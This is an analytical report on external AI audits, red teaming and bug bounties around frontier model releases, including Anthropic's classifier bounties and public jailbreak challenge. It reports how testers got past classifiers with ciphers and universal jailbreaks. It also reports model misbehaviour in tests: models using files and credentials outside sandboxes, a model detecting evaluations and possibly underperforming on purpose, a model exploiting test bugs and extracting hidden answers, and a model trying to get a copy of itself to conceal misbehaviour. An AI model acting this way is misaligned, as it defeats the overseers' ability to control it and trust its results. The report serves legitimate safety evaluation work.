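# External AI Audits and Bounties Before and After a Model's Public Release

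## What external audits and bounties are, and what counts as release

In an external audit, people outside the company that developed an AI model examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's safety claims. Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help. They include trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring. A bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying fault they report. Developers of general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can arrange either one before or after a model's public release. The timing affects what testers can access and what the developer can still do about their findings.

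### Audits, red teaming and bounties

The word "audit" can be used loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a systematic examination by a qualified party with deep access to information the company does not publish. By that standard, they wrote in January 2026, auditing of the most capable AI did not really exist yet. They counted a few early cases, such as a review by the research organisation METR of a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

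Most of what people call external auditing is looser work in which an outside team gets access to a model, runs its own tests and writes up the results. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures or describes a property of a model or company, such as how well the model plans a laboratory procedure. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Both count as external auditing in the loose sense, which is the useful one for a question about timing because both require access at a particular moment.

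Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave dangerously to find its weaknesses. Unlike a benchmark, which scores a system on a fixed set of questions, red-teamers adapt their approach to what the system does. The term's meaning varies, even within OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses it broadly, to include discovering new risks as well as stress-testing existing protections. A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) limited the term to detailed stress tests of safeguards and used "expert probing" for sessions in which specialists judge what a model can do. So a statement that a model "went through external red teaming" doesn't by itself show which of these took place.

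Bounties come from software security, where they are routine. Google alone paid outside researchers $12 million in one year for reporting faults in its software, according to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025). For faults specific to AI, such as a chatbot giving dangerous answers, Longpre found almost nothing comparable in April 2025 beyond some initial programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

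Audits and bounties differ mainly in what the developer pays for. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and no payment depends on the result. Under a bounty, the developer pays only for faults that fit the programme's rules. An auditor can therefore spend a month establishing that a model is bad at something and still get paid, while a bounty hunter would earn nothing for that work. A developer running a bounty learns about particular faults but gets no overall judgement. An unclaimed prize is some evidence that a safeguard holds, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many capable people tried, which the developer may not know if the programme is open.

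### Who does the testing

Longpre sorts testers by their distance from the developer. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, who have the deepest access and extensive expertise. Second-party testers are outsiders who work by arrangement with the developer. Longpre's examples are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, and OpenAI's red-teaming network, a pool of outside experts. Third-party testers are everybody else, including ordinary users, journalists, academics and well-meaning hackers. Groups further from the developer have less access but are larger and more independent, and Longpre concludes that developers need all three.

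Second-party testers come from outside the company but are not fully independent of it. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. A journalist with an ordinary account is free of these ties but lacks the testers' access.

OpenAI, Brundage and colleagues and much of the industry call any tester outside the company "third-party", so most company documents use that term for the people Longpre calls second-party. "Invited outsiders" and "independent outsiders" are less ambiguous terms. Participants in an open bounty are independent outsiders, but if the developer limits the bounty to people it has vetted, they are invited outsiders paid by results. OpenAI describes both groups in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima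 AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It names METR, Apollo Research (an evaluation company) and the British and American government institutes as collaborators, and it separately encourages good-faith security researchers to red-team through its bug bounty.

### What a tester may look for

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, whether or not the public version would agree to do it. To test for one, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. With the safeguards on, refusals would have hidden what the model could do. OpenAI (2026) gives the same reason for lowering safeguards in some outside tests of hacking ability. The public never gets these versions,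 so mostly staff and invited outsiders do this kind of testing. It can start before the developer has finished the safeguards, on a checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training).

A safeguard is weak if a determined user can get past it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to non-public versions of their classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the government testers got past the classifiers. Some of their methods disguised requests in ciphers, and others were universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. The developers then used the findings to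 strengthen the classifiers. Testers can run this kind of test only once the safeguard exists, and any later change to the safeguard or new attack method makes it uncertain again whether the safeguard holds.

The remaining target is harmful behaviour that a model shows when no user is trying to cause harm. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a system that permanently deletes critical files, which neither its developer nor its user intended. Other cases look more strategic than accidental. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) put the initial focus of the organisation's audits on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test. OpenAI has let several outside organisations read its models' written reasoning because the final answer alone may not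 show that a model is doing this.

There are reasons to check for unprompted behaviour both before and after release. It can do damage as soon as anyone uses the model, and the company's own engineers use it first. But a rare accident may show up only after an enormous number of ordinary tasks, and a model does most of those after release.

Developers draw roughly the same lines. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes separate assessments of capabilities and mitigations, and says outsiders may have a role in each. Another Forum report, on testing for dangerous capabilities, excludes the effectiveness of safeguards and the alignment of models as separate subjects. The targets interact, though. A jailbreak for biological questions matters much less if the model can provide only what is already in a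 textbook.

### From training to retirement

A model passes through a series of stages, and the circle of people who can reach it mostly widens until the developer withdraws it.

| Stage | What happens | Who can reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model and saves checkpoints along the way | The teams that work on it |
| Internal deployment | Staff put the model to work on coding, research and the testing of other models | Employees |
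| Outside testing | Invited evaluators examine a checkpoint or a near-final version, sometimes with safeguards lowered | Employees and a few outside testers |
| Limited preview | Approved outside organisations try the model before the public can | Employees, testers and those organisations |
| Public release | The developer opens the model to general use or publishes its weights, the numbers that make it up | Any customer, or anyone at all if the weights are public |
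| Updates | The developer changes the model, its safeguards or the software around it | The public; outsiders see a change early only by invitation |
| Retirement | The developer withdraws the model | Nobody outside the company, except holders of downloaded copies |

The stages can overlap, and their order is not fixed. Internal deployment in particular tends to run alongside external testing. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. Internal deployment can also continue after release. Earlier writers mostly limited the term to models that only the developing company can use. Charnock and colleagues instead apply it to any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use the same model.

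This makes "deployment" an ambiguous term for setting deadlines. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. A "pre-deployment" test may therefore take place after hundreds of employees have been using the model for months. "Public release" is narrower and easier to date. It is the day the general public can first use a model, or download it if the developer publishes the weights. A limited preview comes before release under this definition, even though people outside the company are already using the model.

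A public release usually includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software. An evaluator who sends questions straight to an early checkpoint learns about that checkpoint, but not whether the filters work or whether web access opens a new line of attack.

### The case for each side

The best argument for testing before release is that it can prevent harm outright. The developer can still retrain the model, add a filter, delay the launch or call it off before any member of the public has had a chance to misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The argument is stronger for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Invited testers can also work with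 helpful-only versions and written reasoning that no paying customer will see. And if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is far better for a few people under contract to discover this than for the public to discover it.

Testing before release has its own hazards. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. The incidents resulted from how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities.

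The argument for testing after release starts with the number of users. Longpre estimated in 2025 that about a billion people were using AI systems, in so many languages that an internal team probably lacks a fluent speaker of each. Those users include lawyers, doctors and other experts the developer would struggle to hire in advance. They also use the finished product, with its filters and tools in place. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records that Ilona Cohen of HackerOne argued at a 2024 workshop that red teaming works better the more closely it resembles real use. HackerOne runs bounty programmes, so it has an interest in the matter, but her point seems right for any fault that depends on the finished system.

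Frequent updates are another reason to continue outside scrutiny after release. Developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They found that companies often update systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. A developer that stopped inviting scrutiny at release would soon be relying on tests of a version its customers no longer use.

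Both arguments can be correct because they apply to different faults. A large crowd of testers who arrive after release comes too late if the first successful misuse of a model could kill thousands of people. But a small team with three weeks and an early checkpoint will probably miss a fault that does modest damage each time, in a language or profession that nobody at the company thought about.

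## How an audit before release works

OpenAI gave METR its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before it released the model on 7 August. miclchen lists these dates, from METR's timeline, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 after a similar but shorter evaluation by METR.

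### From contract to system card

An audit before release starts with a contract, which determines much of what the public will eventually read. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The agreements treat every unreleased model as confidential, along with its outputs and any work an assessor produces by using it. Assessors may use their results for non-commercial research if OpenAI approves. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. One excerpt makes an exception for research on the public version of the model. Under that clause, an evaluator may be able to publish a finding that was confidential before release if they can reproduce it on the public version.

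Next, the developer gives the evaluators access to the model. Several outside teams, including METR, tested GPT-5 on subjects that included deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and a selection of its own test results. Teams working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without safeguards. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain data from the tests.

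METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which lets an evaluator's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It gave the model five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

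According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found that the model made moderate gains over Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1, but no sudden jump. On long tasks, METR saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid, and it thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI R&D.

The developer can respond before anything is published. OpenAI responded in detail to the review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. The company had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method instead. After several weeks of exchanges, it changed the fine-tuning process and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

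The last step is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. METR drafted its own summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers the exercise in one sentence of its executive summary, which says that external testing produced findings consistent with Anthropic's judgement about AI R&D. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it as confirmation that the model falls below Anthropic's threshold, which METR had not tried to establish.

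A system card may also report behavior that nobody planned to test. While examining Claude Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to isolate it from other systems, and read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity and reports it for transparency in the model's *System Card* (2026).

### What deeper access adds

How much an evaluator learns depends heavily on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets them fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access gives them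 a full view of the internals.

They combine these into three access levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information and might be enough for a minor update. AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests, and might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information and might suit a model whose abilities have changed drastically, or a release decision that depends on the audit's results.

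"Black-box" access includes access to checkpoints, helpful-only versions, versions with classifiers disabled, and the model's raw reasoning. Evaluators received fairly generous access in 2025 and 2026, but their access to the models themselves was still mostly black-box.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more access will miss fewer dangers. Refusals are the simplest example. SecureBio, which tests models' biological knowledge, compared an OpenAI pre-release checkpoint with other models on two biology tests. Two of those models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than the checkpoint on those they answered. Counting refusals as failures would badly understate what the two models know, but counting only the answers might overstate it if they refused the harder questions. Giving evaluators versions that do not refuse would remove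 this uncertainty.

Other dangers stay hidden even when a model never refuses. Its answers vary between attempts, so evaluators with black-box access may have to ask a question many times to find a rare dangerous answer. With grey-box access, they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words and so estimate the risk more directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach. With white-box access, evaluators can alter the model's internal activity, and researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour that questioning had missed. The case for deeper access is plausible, but it draws on studies of individual techniques, including work on open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues do not measure how many more dangers the same audit would catch at AL3 than at AL1.

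When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the extra access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

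Cheating by a model can greatly change its test results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited bugs in the tests and, in one task, extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. An evaluator who saw only the scores could have greatly overestimated the model. METR trusted neither figure and instead used the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

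Some recent work relies even more on internal information. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who follows AI R&D at the company. It supplemented this with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. METR could not have produced that much evidence itself in two weeks, but it had to take much of it on trust. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies with adequate security share full test reports and transcripts so that evaluators can look for mistakes in the developer's methods.

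A later METR study suggests that a longer look inside a company can matter a great deal. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. METR's study, published in November 2026 after several months of deep access to Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The study also covered newer internal models, so it doesn't show that the September assessment was wrong. But an evaluator with only ten days of API access could hardly have answered the question.

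### How long evaluators get

The table lists some of the documented testing windows. The entries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come directly from Anthropic's system card and METR's summary. Most of the others come from a list by miclchen, who compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original sources.

| Model | Evaluator | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
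| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen, from METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen, from OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
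| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen, from Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen, from Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | miclchen, from OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |
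| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | METR |

These entries are not a representative sample. Many developers say that outsiders tested a model but don't say for how long. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists what OpenAI provided but doesn't include dates for the access. The units vary too. For OpenAI's o3, the system card reports 15 days and METR reports three weeks, which would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

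The length of an access window is also a poor measure of how much work was done in it. Microsoft's red team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is hardly an independent tester. An evaluator who gets a model seven days before launch may have less time than that to test it, because the developer needs the results in time to use them.

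Even so, METR's ten business days in autumn 2026 are only half of the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and try basic attacks, which should reveal obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat runs that failed. A longer audit takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

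### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an evaluation company that looks for deceptive behaviour, one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo published no formal assessment because, according to the system card as quoted by miclchen, it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

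Apollo needed those experiments because of how the model responded to the existing tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, says the model so often recognised it was being evaluated that Apollo could not produce meaningful results. The essay criticises Anthropic for treating this as a minor procedural detail when it should have been a serious warning.

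The complaint seems fair. Apollo's silence was not a clean result, but anyone counting the outside organisations that had "tested" Opus 4.6 could easily have mistaken it for one. At most twelve days passed between the first checkpoint and the launch, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Still, the case is weaker evidence about time than it first appears, because although a month might have been enough to build more realistic tests, the model might have recognised those as well. In a short window, evaluators can run the tests they already have and report when those stop working, but they don't have time to replace them.

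### The version tested and the version released

Evaluators who start early often test a version of the model that is never released. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, METR tested a version called "Model 3 Early". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, the blogger thezvi writes that this version was stronger at AI R&D than the released model. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the final model to stay below a risk threshold, but offers no evidence beyond the difference in capability.

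If the tested version is more capable than the released one, a finding that it does not reach a given dangerous level of capability probably holds for the release too. If further training makes the final model more capable, that finding may be out of date by launch. Even a small change can matter for safeguards, because a filter that blocked an attack on one checkpoint may be released with a model that answers differently.

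Auditors who wait for the finished model can test the version that will be released, but they have less time. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a "railfree" version. A longer audit period makes it more likely that the tested model will differ from the released one, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. Anthropic lets outsiders test different iterations, with or without training against harmful answers. This is reasonable if the published summary identifies which version produced each result.

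### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the two. In the test, it might follow rules more carefully or hide an ability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

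The same report describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Training may well have made the model better behaved, but some of the improvement could come from the model recognising that the sandbox was a trap. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

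Reading the model's reasoning helps if the model writes down its suspicions. Anthropic checked for deliberate underperformance in Opus 4.6 by having AI review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, another LessWrong commentary, Anthropic assumes that the model would probably mention such a plan at least sometimes, though not necessarily every time. According to the commentary, this assumption is doubtful for more capable models, where it would matter most. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its best models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

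GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since training could have taught the model to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Its separate reviews of developers' risk reports are one attempt to see further inside the companies.

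### Access and permission to publish

Before release, outsiders can test a model only if its developer agrees. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR did in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also lists evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could do without the companies' involvement because the models were already released.

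METR depends on developers more for access than for money. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it can survive without fees from developers. But it can't examine an unreleased model if the developer doesn't invite it back.

Developers also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The public version of METR's November study of Anthropic omits some of the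 findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, the omitted parts include an analysis of what might slow AI research down.

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to explain the things being evaluated. Employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less, which would weaken an assessment that relies on a questionnaire and an interview, as one of Mythos 5.1 did.

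Developers have good reasons for confidentiality. OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share sensitive information it otherwise couldn't, and that its reviews also catch factual errors. Charnock and colleagues point out that leaked details of a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers, and that an evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR supports the principle of review and calls it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

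Those reasons justify withholding a working jailbreak or the details of a training method, but not a general veto over conclusions about risk. OpenAI could write its informal understanding with METR into the contract without making its secrets less safe. Findings are harder to handle when an evaluator cannot explain them without revealing a secret, as may be true of some of the omissions from the November study. In those cases, the evaluator should at least be free to tell readers that something is missing and that it affected the conclusion, as METR did.

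## Bounties run before release

Outsiders can't look for faults in something they can't use, so a bounty before release has to provide access as well as money. Providing access was easy for Microsoft in June 2013, when it offered up to $11,000 for each critical vulnerability found in the Internet Explorer 11 preview during its first 30 days. Anyone could download the preview, so Microsoft didn't need to select testers, and it still had time to fix what they found before releasing the finished browser.

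### Why Microsoft paid during the test period

Microsoft already received many bug reports for free. Katie Moussouris, the security strategist who launched the bounties, recalls in a retrospective reposted on sec.today that executives had once vowed never to pay for bug reports. She spent about three years changing their minds. Data about brokers, companies that bought vulnerabilities from researchers, finally persuaded them. Brokers had begun to send Microsoft more Internet Explorer bugs than researchers sent directly. Brokers such as the Zero Day Initiative also kept a bug private for only 120 days before publishing the details.

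Many brokers did not buy faults in beta software. Moussouris explained in Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013), where she announced the bounties, that some researchers therefore held their findings until the finished version came out. A bounty during the beta gave them a buyer when they had few others. In Microsoft's *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013), she added that this timing mattered more than offering the most money.

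Microsoft received no reports serious enough for a security bulletin during the first 30 days of the Internet Explorer 10 beta. It received several qualifying reports in the equivalent period for Internet Explorer 11, according to Microsoft's *Bounty news update bountiful harvest* (2013). The Hacker News (2013) counted 15 bugs from six researchers, who earned just over $28,000. Moussouris's retrospective gives 18 reports and a slightly lower total payout.

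A comparison of two browser versions is weak evidence, since the newer one may have had more bugs. The entrants' reporting histories are better evidence. According to Microsoft's *New bounty programs one week in* (2013), some entrants had previously reported bugs only through brokers and only after the beta period, which is what Microsoft would expect if its explanation was right.

### How Anthropic's private bounty worked

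In August 2024 Anthropic announced a bounty on a safeguard it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as hacking and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants got early access to the safeguard, but the model it protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already public with weaker protection. Someone who broke the safeguard would therefore have gained little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

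The safeguard consisted of "constitutional classifiers". Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has an AI model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks requests, and another can cut off an answer partway.

About 800 people applied to join the test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). An AI model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 participants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

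All participants received the same ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. To decide what counted as an answer, Anthropic put each question to a helpful-only model and listed the important details in its replies. An AI grader then checked how many of those details a participant's answer contained. The answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's average. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. Anthropic paid more for each additional question answered.

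None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed more than five. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but it had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged an answer. Because the classifier itself had worked, testing it alone could have missed the error.

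Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the classifiers. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with over 30 on the easiest.

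Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a partial one would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reasoning is that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only a few is far less dangerous. That is reasonable for a long project but weaker where one or two answers would be enough, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges less protection against such threats. The bounty still rewarded partial success. Anthropic received no universal jailbreak but paid out $95,000, about $3,000 of it to people who answered a survey about their hours and the rest for jailbreak reports.

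### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to break it. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader showed them whether each answer passed. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

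The classifiers held for five days, but four entrants passed all eight levels over the last two days. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web post that accompanied the paper, describes one of their jailbreaks as universal and another as borderline. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic estimated that the four entrants each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After passing seven levels, they needed at least three more hours to pass the last.

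| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | Open to all; 339 passed the first question |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten CBRN questions | Eight chemical-weapons questions |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | Automated grading throughout |
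| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Too much changed between the tests to conclude that an open crowd finds what an invited group misses. The most important change was probably in the rate of false refusals. The prototype in the private bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it harder to attack but impractical to sell. Anthropic reported that an updated system increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it did not publish a separate figure for the demonstration.

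The grader probably helped attackers too. Anthropic notes that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow its instructions, which is much slower and harder. The crowds are also difficult to compare, because the figure of 339 leaves out everyone who failed the first question. Total effort was fairly similar, so a large difference in hours does not explain the results. To isolate the effect of opening a bounty to everyone, Anthropic would need an invited group and an open crowd to attack the same classifiers under the same rules.

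Later accounts can confuse the two tests. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions a "bug bounty program" that produced one universal jailbreak. The term appears to refer to the public demonstration, since the private bounty produced none.

### The bounty before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). Participants from the earlier programme and new recruits attacked unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public. The bounty ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the May programme as a pre-launch version of the continuing one.

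Four days is very little time to deal with a late report. Anthropic said the bounty and other red teaming had revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had effective remedies for all of them. A developer can repair a classifier without retraining the main model. In Anthropic's tests, producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

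For those tests, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from the private bounty into an earlier and a later half, generated variations on the earlier attacks and trained a classifier on them. Successful attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false refusals on a set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic also expects some future attacks to require entirely different defences.

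Anthropic's two launch reports give no participant numbers, hours or total payments for the May bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign on the same model but doesn't identify it as the May bounty. Participants sent 695,000 requests and found 13 jailbreaks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions. Four of these got answers to all eight, with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and took 27 hours on average to find. So invited participants got past at least one later version of the classifiers too.

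Anthropic then redesigned the classifiers and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and detailed answers, and less for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions. In one round, participants sent 569,000 requests without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the same system, but this took substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why the bounty missed them. The experts may have had better tools or more time, or the bounty may not have attracted people with the same skills.

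### What participants can disclose

A private bounty, like an audit, needs some secrecy, and publishing its questions would also spoil the test. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, classifier details, model information or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. By March 2026 these rules mainly covered work on deployed systems, with occasional rounds on classifiers that Anthropic hoped to launch. Anthropic also ran a bounty before the launch of Claude Fable 5.

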